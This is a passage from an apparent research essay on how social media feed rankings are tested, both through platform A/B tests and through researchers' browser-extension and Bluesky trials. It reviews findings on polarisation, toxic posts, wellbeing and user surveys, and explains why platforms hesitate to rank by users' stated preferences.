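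Even a small difference in response rates can make the bounds too wide to detect a small effect. If 2.02 per cent of people reply in one arm and 2.00 per cent in the other, the bounds are one point apart, as wide as the effect the team wants to find. The first step in the analysis is therefore to compare response rates. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment that researchers ran from outside the platforms, reports that 53 per cent of participants completed a later survey, with no significant differences between arms. A high response rate also limits the possible bias, because there are fewer non-respondents whose behaviour can change. This is a stronger reason to pay people to answer than the saving in invitations.

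### When one arm affects the other

An A/B test is supposed to predict what will happen when everyone gets the new ranking. The prediction can be wrong if the arms influence each other, which they can do on a platform because they share friends, creators and training data.

Shared data are the least obvious of these. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to the treatment group. The control group also began to consume more of it, although its algorithm had not changed. Clicks from the treatment group had trained the models that served both groups, so the difference between the groups understated the effect.

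Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Every recommender has to divide its recommendations between posts that people have already shown they like and unfamiliar ones that would provide new data. Li and colleagues prove that in a simple model, an algorithm that experiments too little can do very well in a test because it learns from the other arm's experiments without showing its own users the recommendations that fail. After launch, it no longer gets that data. This could mislead the weekly-question team if its ranking tries more unfamiliar posts than the old one does, since the control arm would get some of the benefit. As a check, the paper proposes increasing the share of users who get the seemingly better algorithm in stages. If average results across all users get worse as the share rises, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

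If 5 per cent of viewers have the new ranking, a creator still gets most of her audience through the old one, so she has little reason to change what she makes. The test would then miss any improvement in what creators post and any flood of imitations designed to score well.

Randomising creators instead makes the two groups compete for views. Suppose each creator gets 100 views and the platform boosts a random half of the creators. If the boosted creators rise to 110 views and the others fall to 90, the test shows a gain of 20 views per creator, but boosting everyone would leave them all at 100. Sometimes a platform has no alternative. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) explains that Douyin can test certain features only on creators, even though many of the outcomes it cares about concern viewers.

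The usual remedy is to divide both viewers and creators between the arms and show viewers only posts by creators in their own arm. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the loss this causes at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They gave every arm the same ranking, so any difference had to come from the isolation. With 10 per cent of viewers in an arm, cutting its share of creators from 70 to 10 per cent reduced the time people spent watching new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3 per cent. The loss across the whole feed was about a tenth as large. The loss isn't necessarily smaller on a bigger platform. If a viewer's enjoyment depends on rare, exceptionally good matches, removing nine tenths of the creators reduces it by the same proportion however many posts remain. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating the loss before the test and choosing a different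 design if it is too large.

A platform that has randomised both sides without isolating them can also compare two estimates. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) shows that, in a simplified market, its new method underestimates the true effect and the standard method overestimates it. If that holds on a real platform, the true effect is between the two estimates.

The weekly-question test can reasonably randomise only viewers, since its main outcome is what viewers say. To learn how creators respond, the company could launch the ranking in some countries several months before the others. That comparison would include a few dozen countries at most, so it could detect only large changes in what people post.

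### Testing a button that few people press

When a platform tests a new ranking, everyone in the treatment arm gets it, but a button such as "not interested" mainly affects the people who press it. Comparing them with everyone else is misleading, because people press the button when something is annoying them. If they start out 0.3 SD less satisfied than other users and the button helps them by 0.2 SD, they will still be 0.1 SD less satisfied afterwards, and the button will look harmful. Comparing the same people before and after is not much better, because they tend to press the button after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway.

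The company can't randomly make people use a button, but it can randomly remind them that it exists. Everyone keeps the control, and half of them, chosen at random, see a prompt that explains it. Suppose the prompt raises use from 1 to 10 per cent, and the control improves its users' satisfaction by 0.2 SD. The prompt then changes what 9 per cent of people do, and the average difference between the two groups is

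0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 SD

Detecting that difference takes 15.7/0.018² ≈ 48,400 respondents per arm. The team estimates the effect on the people who responded to the prompt by dividing the difference by the increase in use, which gives 0.018/0.09 = 0.2. This estimate is imprecise even with this many respondents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.34.

A tenfold rise in use is optimistic, because it equals the best result that any platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues. If the prompt raised use only to 4 per cent, the average difference would fall to 0.006 SD and the test would need nine times as many respondents, about 436,000 per arm. It is therefore worth spending a few weeks finding a prompt that works before running the main test.

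The calculation also assumes that the prompt affects satisfaction only by getting people to use the control. But some people may be pleased that the company seems to care, and others irritated by the interruption. Showing the comparison group an equally prominent message about something unrelated, such as the dark colour scheme, would account for the irritation but not the pleasure.

The answer applies only to people who use the control when reminded, so it doesn't cover people like Joanna, the Facebook user with health anxiety, who needed no reminder. To learn about them, a platform could wait until someone presses the button and then randomly choose between its current response and a stronger one. This test also needs far fewer respondents, because everybody in the comparison has used the control. If the stronger response raised satisfaction by 0.2 SD, about 390 respondents per arm would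 be enough to detect it.

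## What can outside researchers test without the platform's help?

A platform can run all of these tests on its own users, but it doesn't have to publish the results, and it is unlikely to try a ranking it wouldn't want to launch. Outside researchers can run their own tests with a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their computer's browser. Researchers have used extensions to audit Twitter's timeline and YouTube's feedback buttons. An extension can also change the feed, so a research team can randomly assign volunteers different rankings and question them for months.

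### How an extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and displays them. An extension can intercept the posts on the way. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which reports a larger and longer trial than earlier ones of this kind, describes the steps:

1. The extension asks the platform for the first 50 or so posts it has selected.
2. It sends the text of these posts to the researchers' server.
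3. A program on the server scores the posts and can reorder them, remove some or add new ones.
4. The server returns the new list after half a second, and the browser displays it as usual.

Advertisements stay where they were, as do pictures and videos without text. The control group's posts are also sent out and returned, but without changes. Every group therefore waits equally long, usually a second or two in total, so a slow feed can't explain a difference between them.

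Adding posts is harder than reordering them, because outside researchers can't search all the posts on the platform. The researchers in this trial regularly collected posts from public sources, such as news outlets and politicians, and added some of them to participants' feeds.

The extension can also insert a survey question that looks much like a post. Researchers can place it just after a particular kind of post and ask how the reader feels at that moment, which they couldn't do by email.

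### Five rankings on three platforms

The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 adults to either the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives had won a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two.

The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. The researchers measured it by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The table compares each ranking with the ordinary feeds. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

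| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and outrage | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
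| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

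Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other side, normally about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by around 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the researchers equate the change with reversing two and a half years of growth.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. In the browsers that the researchers could track, participants averaged only about six minutes a day on Facebook, two on Reddit and three on X, so the increase on X was about 11 per cent.

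However, the results for time probably don't describe all five rankings. They are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Bridging rankings combined, whereas a simple average of the five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people with the same start date, and the control group's start dates match those of the Bridging rankings, which began a month before the others. That leaves almost nobody to compare with users of the three later rankings. One of those three, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

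The trial also found no detectable change in wellbeing, which the researchers measured with five questions, such as how often people had felt cheerful in the past two weeks. The estimate was −0.003 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. This range makes an average effect of 0.05 SD unlikely among people like the participants.

"Six months" is how long the researchers collected data, but the surveys cover a shorter period. By the last survey, in January, the rankings had been running for three to four and a half months.

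### Worse experiences that behaviour didn't reveal

The experience index combined the Neely Center's four survey questions about good and bad experiences on each platform. Across the five rankings, the index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

The evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The researchers named ten primary outcomes in advance, and a common correction for testing ten outcomes requires a p-value below 0.005. The published estimates imply a p-value of about 0.002 for the experience index and about 0.02 for polarisation.

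Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and notes that the researchers hadn't really tested the rankings on users beforehand. The paper adds that participants may have missed political posts from accounts they follow. Missing those posts can't be the whole explanation, because Add News removed nothing, while Diverse Approval replaced political posts and hardly changed the index. The paper doesn't report results for the four questions separately, so we can't tell whether people learned less, felt less connected or saw more that upset them.

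The Challenging Stereotypes ranking is the clearest case for asking users. People who had it liked, shared and otherwise engaged about 11 per cent more across the three platforms than the control group did, and their total active time hardly changed. A company that looked only at behaviour would probably have judged it an improvement. Measured polarisation also fell slightly, though the result was inconclusive. The ranking's downside showed up only in people's answers to questions about their experiences.

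The trial tested the researchers' goals, so its results aren't evidence against ranking by what users say they want. Nobody asked the participants whether they would like more news or more posts that defy stereotypes, and no ranking learned from their answers about posts. During the competition, entrants asked whether they could collect information from users and personalise the ranking with it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* says there were no plans for this. The organisers liked the idea of giving users more control, but they also wanted to find good defaults, since most people won't use controls, and to keep the experiment simple.

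### Anger in the moment

This trial put one question a week into people's feeds, which turned out to be too few. The researchers analysed about 10,800 answers, little more than one per participant over the whole trial, and found no significant effects.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, asked far more often. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and included 1,256 American users of X. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some people's feeds for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

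In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that treated participants saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In another, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Participants answered an average of 12 to 14 short surveys about their emotions, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
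|---|---|---|
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |

There was no detectable change in how calm or excited people felt, how long they spent on X, or how often they liked and reposted. About three quarters noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which means few people can have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

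The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the end. When the researchers asked participants afterwards how often social media had made them feel various emotions during the week, the groups didn't differ significantly, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. The placement of the questions may also matter. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group saw the survey just below a hostile post, while the treated group saw it in the same place without the post. The comparison therefore measures people's feelings when the difference between the feeds was greatest, and the average effect over a whole session could be much smaller.

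### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts over a longer period worsened people's mental health, although one might expect an improvement if hostile posts make people angry. The study's extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit and, in most cases, closed the gap so that nothing appeared to be missing. A post counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least a third of people would call it rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The filter cut such content from 7.8 per cent of what people saw to almost nothing.

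After six weeks, the 664 people in the analysis answered standard questionnaires about symptoms of anxiety and depression. Symptoms were 0.15 standard deviations worse with the filter, and the share of people above the usual cutoff for moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Control participants who had a similar amount of content hidden at random did no worse than people with nothing hidden, so the harm doesn't seem to come from seeing fewer posts.

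The researchers' main explanation is that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. An angry post from a cousin is unpleasant to read, but you learn what he is upset about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD with the filter, though fewer people answered the loneliness questions because the researchers added them partway through. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users rather than celebrities and organisations. It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are based more on topics than on personal ties.

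This is a careful experiment with a surprising result, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. In an earlier experiment, staying off Facebook for five extra weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD, and the central estimate here is two and a half times that. The result also seems inconsistent with the larger trial, where lowering toxic posts changed wellbeing by 0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Both could be right, since the larger trial's ranking still left toxic posts further down the feed and its wellbeing questions didn't ask about symptoms.

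The results on anger are easier to reconcile with those on mental health, because someone could be less angry while scrolling but lonelier after six weeks. If so, a platform that asked only how people felt during a session would choose the filter, while one that asked about loneliness might not.

The participants hadn't asked for the filter either. The recruitment advertisements promised a paid chance to improve their social media experience without saying how, and treated users were no more likely than others to report that their experience had changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting each user decide whether to open them, or filtering friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. Letting users decide would also give a platform explicit feedback about which hostile posts they want to see.

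### Who is left at the end

Extension trials lose people at every stage, as the figures for the largest one show.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the last survey, in January | 3,739 |

The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), set an upper limit of 12,000 people for the last survey. Many participants didn't understand when they would be paid, which the researchers think may be why so many uninstalled the extension at once.

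These losses affect whom the results describe more than they affect the comparison between rankings. Everyone had an ordinary feed for at least two weeks after signing up, so a new ranking can't have driven away people who left in the first week. Later, the groups completed surveys at similar rates. But people who let researchers record their feeds for months in return for $10 and a chance to win $500 may care less about privacy than most users, or have more time.

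Participants also had to do at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing on a computer. An extension can't change the feed on a phone, where most people scroll, so participants could still see the ordinary ranking there. The researchers argue that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform used them everywhere, but by the same reasoning, the rankings would also worsen people's experiences more. If half of someone's scrolling was on a phone and effects grow in proportion to use, full exposure would double both effects, to 0.054 SD less polarisation and a 0.076 SD worse experience.

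Creators had no reason to change what they made, just as in a platform's own small tests. The researchers expect creators' responses to add to the benefit if a platform adopts such a ranking, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers reward.

Recruitment cost over $400,000, or about $107 per person who answered the last survey. More than 80 per cent of that was spent on finding people, and the researchers believe they used most of the American consumer research industry's capacity for a few weeks. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) studies rank more cheaply, using screenshots of Reddit's popular page. This is a sensible way to learn what catches people's attention, but it can't show how months with a different feed would affect them.

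### Experiments on open networks

On Bluesky, outsiders can run their own feeds, so they don't need to intercept anything. They decide the ranking, have access to the network's public posts rather than a short list a platform has already selected, and can reach people on their phones.

*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026), registered in April 2026, describes a trial on the Trending News feed that Graze runs on Bluesky. The trial has nine separate versions of the feed, or "worlds", with about 1,000 users each. Three worlds use the current ranking rule, and the other six use two new rules that rank posts by how many interactions they get per view. The new rankings were due to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026.

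Researchers can measure luck by running several worlds with the same rule. If a news story gets 12 per cent of the attention in one world and 3 per cent in another, the rule can't be the reason for the difference. Early likes may have moved the story up in the first world, where the higher position brought it more likes. Separate worlds also reduce the data-sharing problem of ordinary A/B tests.

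This trial makes little use of what users say. It measures a post's quality by how often people liked, shared or otherwise responded to it in a separate chronological feed, and a satisfaction survey is only one of the secondary measures. The results could show which rule spreads attention more fairly among equally popular posts, but they will be weaker evidence of whether readers are glad they read those posts.

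Behaviour is also hard to interpret on an open network. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a personalised Bluesky feed for academic work, found that people were much more likely to like or repost what appeared near the top. Only about 5 per cent of the likes in its data came within a minute of someone opening the feed. People may come across the same post elsewhere on Bluesky, so a later like may have nothing to do with the feed. Asking a random sample of readers about posts they have just seen in the feed would avoid much of this uncertainty.

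Several of the people behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, free software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create their own ranking. To run an experiment, researchers would still have to assign the rankings at random.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to engagement ranking or to ranking by their stated preferences and then followed them for months. Existing studies each cover part of this. Kim and colleagues had people arrange a mock feed for someone else, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had people compare two versions of their own feed side by side. In an online experiment, researchers recommended one article to each person based on that person's ideal preferences.

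*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) probably comes closest. People interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed 48 per cent of the time, and the baseline 29 per cent of the time. For people who set out their wishes manually in a structured format, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, which is not a clear difference. How researchers ask therefore seems to matter a good deal. But liking a new feed at first is weak evidence that people will still like it later.

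The missing trial of ranking by stated preferences would need three groups of users, with feeds drawn from the same pool of posts. The first group would keep the platform's order. The second would see posts ranked by the researchers' own predictions of engagement, and the third would see them ranked by predicted answers to questions such as "Do you want to see more posts like this?" Without the second group, a poor result for stated preferences might only mean that a small university team had built a worse recommender than X's.

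As in a platform's own test, all the groups would answer the same questions about posts, and the researchers would judge the rankings by answers to other questions, including some about loneliness and other parts of life outside the app. At the end, they could let each person try each ranking for a few days and then choose one. This choice would still be a stated preference, but it would be much better informed.

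Such a trial looks feasible. If the researchers had split the earlier trial's 9,386 participants evenly into three groups, and the surveys had been as precise, they could have expected to detect differences of about 0.04 SD on the experience index and 0.06 SD in wellbeing. The first is about the size of the decline they found. A browser extension would still limit the trial to computers and to posts that the platform's engagement ranking had mostly selected. Graze's feed avoids both limits and has about as many users, although people who add a news feed to Bluesky are hardly typical. Its trial already includes a satisfaction survey, so a follow-up could use the answers to rank the posts in some of the worlds.

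## Why do platforms hold back from acting on what users say?

A platform could run the missing trial on its own users without recruiting anyone. Several platforms already predict how people would answer a survey about each post, and they know that people's answers can differ from their behaviour. As Cunningham and colleagues note, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

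Platforms ignore users' answers in large part because they sell attention to advertisers, which is the usual explanation. But companies also judge changes by short tests, worry about rivals, and have learned that survey answers can end up in front of a jury. These obstacles need separate remedies. Longer tests would not protect companies from lawsuits, for example, and neither change would reduce their dependence on advertising.

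### What attention is worth

A platform that lives on advertising earns roughly

daily income = users × minutes per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

Suppose a million people each spend 30 minutes a day on an app that shows one advertisement every two minutes and earns one cent from each. The app earns $150,000 a day. If people spend 20 per cent less time there, it earns $120,000, and to make up the difference it would have to show advertisements 25 per cent more often or charge 25 per cent more for each one.

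A loss of that size is realistic for some changes. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered largely by date. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. Several other platforms said their own long-running tests had shown substantial losses, which lasted for months or years.

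These figures don't reliably show what platforms would lose by acting on what users say, though. Few people who ask for a better feed want a chronological one. The chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments also raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The tests changed only the participants' feeds, while their friends and favourite creators kept posting to suit the old ranking.

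By contrast, watch time or engagement rose in the published tests of survey predictions at Kuaishou and on Facebook's Reels. Giving users' answers a little weight seems not to reduce engagement, at least for a few weeks. Platforms lose engagement or revenue when users' answers conflict with their behaviour and the platform follows the answers. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, a website paid by the click would have earned nearly a quarter less from recommendations fitted to people's ideal preferences than from those fitted to their actual ones.

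Advertisers don't always want more engagement either. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press among the reasons platforms give weight to quality scores that lower engagement in the short run. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher on the basis that people were likely to comment on or share them. Two of the platforms at the workshop also ranked political or health content differently from the rest. Engagement and people's answers seem to diverge most on political posts, which are presumably a small enough part of most feeds that platforms can accept the lost engagement.

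Court documents suggest that time spent has been an important goal at Meta. School districts in several US states are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google over harm to their pupils. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), they quote an internal Meta document from 2016 that set a goal of raising time spent by 12 per cent. They also quote an Instagram plan for 1.5 billion daily users to spend an average of 40 minutes a day in 2023, and for 1.95 billion to spend 46 minutes in 2026. The districts say this shows that Zuckerberg misled Congress when he testified that he doesn't set his teams such goals.

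The districts' lawyers picked these documents to help win their case. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Still, a numerical target is hard to take out of context, and Zuckerberg confirmed the 12 per cent goal under questioning.

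The Instagram plan is also less damning than it first appears, because it depends more on people joining and staying than on each one scrolling for longer. It would raise total use from 60 to about 90 billion minutes a day, with 30 per cent more users and 15 per cent more time per user. The company therefore has a reason to care what users think of the app, provided that their opinion affects whether they stay.

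### Early losses and late gains

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, and some changes that users would welcome look bad for longer than that. Demoting tabloid-style videos, for example, lowered YouTube's watch time at three weeks but had raised it by three months. When YouTube began maximising watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks dropped at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run.

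Facebook saw the reverse when it removed quality terms from some users' ranking. The change raised their activity at first but had lowered it after two years. People apparently click on clickbait for a while, then learn to expect disappointment and open the app less.

Staff may have little reason to wait for such results. Suppose a change lowers activity by 0.5 per cent at first, but the effect rises steadily to a gain of 0.5 per cent after a year and stays there. The average effect is −0.25 per cent in the first six months and +0.25 per cent in the next six. Over two years, the change produces a net gain. But several of the Meta goals in the districts' brief cover half a year, and a team with a six-month target would have to report a loss. The people who proposed the change may be working on something else by the time activity increases.

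Platforms can reasonably reject changes that start badly, because most early losses may be lasting. If ten changes each reduce activity by 0.5 per cent in the first two weeks, and only two of them eventually raise it by 0.5 per cent, launching all ten would reduce activity by 3 per cent overall. The company can't tell in advance which two to keep.

However, the platform can find out while losing little activity. Keeping all ten running for a year on separate groups, each with 1 per cent of users, would reduce total activity by at most 0.05 per cent, and launching the two successes would then raise it by about 1 per cent. The main drawbacks are the long wait and that each group is unavailable for other long experiments.

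Longer tests wouldn't favour every change users ask for, because short tests can miss losses too. In an earlier Facebook experiment with a feed ordered partly by date, time spent was down by only 3 per cent after ten days, but it was still falling when the experiment ended. The 20 per cent loss in 2020 came from a different experiment, so the two figures don't measure a single decline over time, but they do suggest that a two-week test would have understated the loss from that feed.

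The reversals at YouTube and Facebook also involved quality scores, which don't measure what a particular user wants. The evidence for survey answers is weaker because it consists of unpublished reports by platforms, which found that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, only some of the models showed this correlation, and it depended on how the question was worded and whether the platform counted views or sessions.

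Even where the correlation between users' answers and retention is real, it may reflect how companies choose their questions. If a company tries eight questions and keeps only the two whose answers track retention, users' wishes and the company's interests will seem to agree, partly because it dropped the other six.

Senior executives can overrule the results of a short test. When Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family in 2018, Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He could announce a loss like that because he controls the company, whereas an engineer in charge of one term in the ranking score doesn't have that authority.

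Two years later Facebook seems to have been more cautious. According to press reports about internal documents, it tested a ranking that demoted posts it expected users to call "bad for the world". The test reduced such posts, but people also opened the app less often, and Facebook then adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce the number of sessions. If these reports are right, Facebook limited how far it acted on users' answers in order to avoid losing sessions. Outsiders can't tell whether the drop would have lasted, and Facebook couldn't have learned this from a short test either.

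Platforms sometimes delay because other work takes priority. The districts' brief shows that in 2009 an engineer suggested to Zuckerberg that parents should be able to supervise their children's accounts. Chris Cox, an executive, replied that the idea seemed "nice to have" and "a bunch of work". Facebook introduced such tools in 2023. The plaintiffs blame fear of losing teenage users and quote later documents that support this, but the 2009 reply reads more like that of a busy manager with other priorities. A proposal to act on survey answers also has to compete for engineers, and it is at a disadvantage if nobody's target depends on it.

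### Rivals, creators and friends

A platform that cuts the time people spend on it when its rivals don't may just send those people to a rival. Suppose a woman spends an hour each evening on a video app, and starts leaving after 40 minutes when the app turns off autoplay. She is probably better off if she then reads a book, but she gains very little if she opens another video app. In both cases, the first app loses a third of what it earned from her.

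Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, apparently thinks about time competitively. According to the districts' brief, he described his stretch goal as getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent worldwide. A minute that moves from Instagram to TikTok hurts that goal twice as much as a minute that moves to a book, because Instagram loses a minute and TikTok gains one.

But a platform that shows restraint doesn't necessarily lose out to competitors. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective system 2 decides whether to open an app, so an app that wastes less of people's time will attract more visits. If people mostly open apps out of habit or boredom, the most moreish app has the advantage. Both kinds of visit are common, and they are hard to tell apart in the logs.

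Competition among creators can also change what a ranking achieves. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game within a single platform. Each creator decides how much quality to put into a post and how many tricks, such as a misleading headline or needless outrage. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the post better for the user, while tricks make it worse and take less effort. A user then arrives, and the platform recommends the highest-scoring post among those the user would accept. A creator gains only if the platform recommends her post.

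In a simplified version with invented numbers, a user's utility from a post is 1 + quality − tricks, and she refuses any post with a utility below zero. Engagement is quality + tricks. Each unit of quality costs the creator 10, and the creator is willing to spend 50 if it helps to win.

| How the platform ranks | Quality | Tricks | User's utility | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks are free | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
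| By engagement, each trick costs 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| By quality | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under engagement ranking, the creator adds tricks until the user is about to refuse the post. Users tolerate more tricks in a better post, so quality and tricks rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove this in their model and find the same correlation in Twitter data. The user gets zero utility however good the post is. She would do better with a random feed, where creators have no reason to improve quality or add tricks.

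Making tricks harder doesn't help her in this example. The creator still needs them to win, so less effort goes into quality. Platforms that hide how their ranking works to make it harder to game might therefore get worse posts.

In the table, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement, but Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more once creators have adapted to the ranking. They also suggest that a platform that ranks by engagement may lose users in a competitive market. That makes sense, because people who get nothing from a feed have no reason to stay when a slightly better alternative appears.

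This argument appeals to platforms' self-interest, but they might still not change their ranking, for two reasons. First, a platform can't observe quality directly, and if it used predicted survey answers instead, creators would learn to imitate whatever the model scores highly. Second, an ordinary A/B test would show the loss of engagement from existing posts but not the benefit of any better posts that creators might make once everyone had the new ranking.

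The model also assumes that users know exactly how good a post is before they open it, so it leaves out clickbait, which works because people can't tell. Engagement ranking is therefore probably worse for real users than the model suggests.

Users can also be stuck on a platform because other users are on it. Suppose the 30 pupils in a class make all their plans on one app. Each would pay $5 a month for the app to disappear for everybody, but anyone who left alone would miss the plans and be $20 worse off, so all 30 stay. Economists call this a collective trap. The platform's retention figures would look excellent, and a survey about single posts wouldn't reveal the trap either, because the pupils may like most of what they see. The platform would have to ask whether they would prefer that nobody in their class used the app, and probably no team there would want to know the answer.

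### Survey answers in court

When a company asks users about harm, it creates a record of what it knew. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had harmed her mental health. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that a majority of the jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent, and had known their platforms could harm minors but failed to warn users adequately. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta did in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

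The jury relied heavily on the companies' own documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. Meta's research on young users, much of which a former employee had leaked in 2021, included a survey of over 50,000 people in ten countries. In it, 48 per cent of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. Most of the internal evidence at the trial concerned Meta, and the newspaper links this to the jury's decision to hold Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent. Jurors may have had other reasons, but a company lawyer could easily conclude that Meta received the larger share because it had asked users more questions.

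The sum is trivial for Meta, but many other cases are pending. Damages in one that began in August could reach a trillion dollars, according to *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

The best-known allegation that a company stopped asking users concerns a Meta study code-named Project Mercury. This account comes from the school districts' brief. In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to combine surveys with data from the apps and from people's phones. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had biased the participants' answers.

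The plaintiffs say some staff disagreed. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether the media could really have caused the whole effect. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid their research on cigarettes. In December 2020, the US Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The company answered "No", which the plaintiffs call a lie.

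Meta disputes this account. Stone says the study's method was flawed. According to him, the pilot tested whether the study's designers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to. "Unfortunately, they did not", he wrote in a statement quoted by Legal Reader, and he said this was why the study went no further.

Stone's objection is scientifically reasonable. People who give up Facebook for a week know they have given it up, and those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better regardless of its actual effect on them. The problem affects every study of this kind, including the published one on leaving Facebook before the 2020 election.

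The concern about expectations is a weaker reason for dropping the question altogether. The researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no improvement also felt better. Or Meta could have tested different rankings, since people in an A/B test don't know which feed they have. It could also have published the pilot with a warning that expectations may have affected the results.

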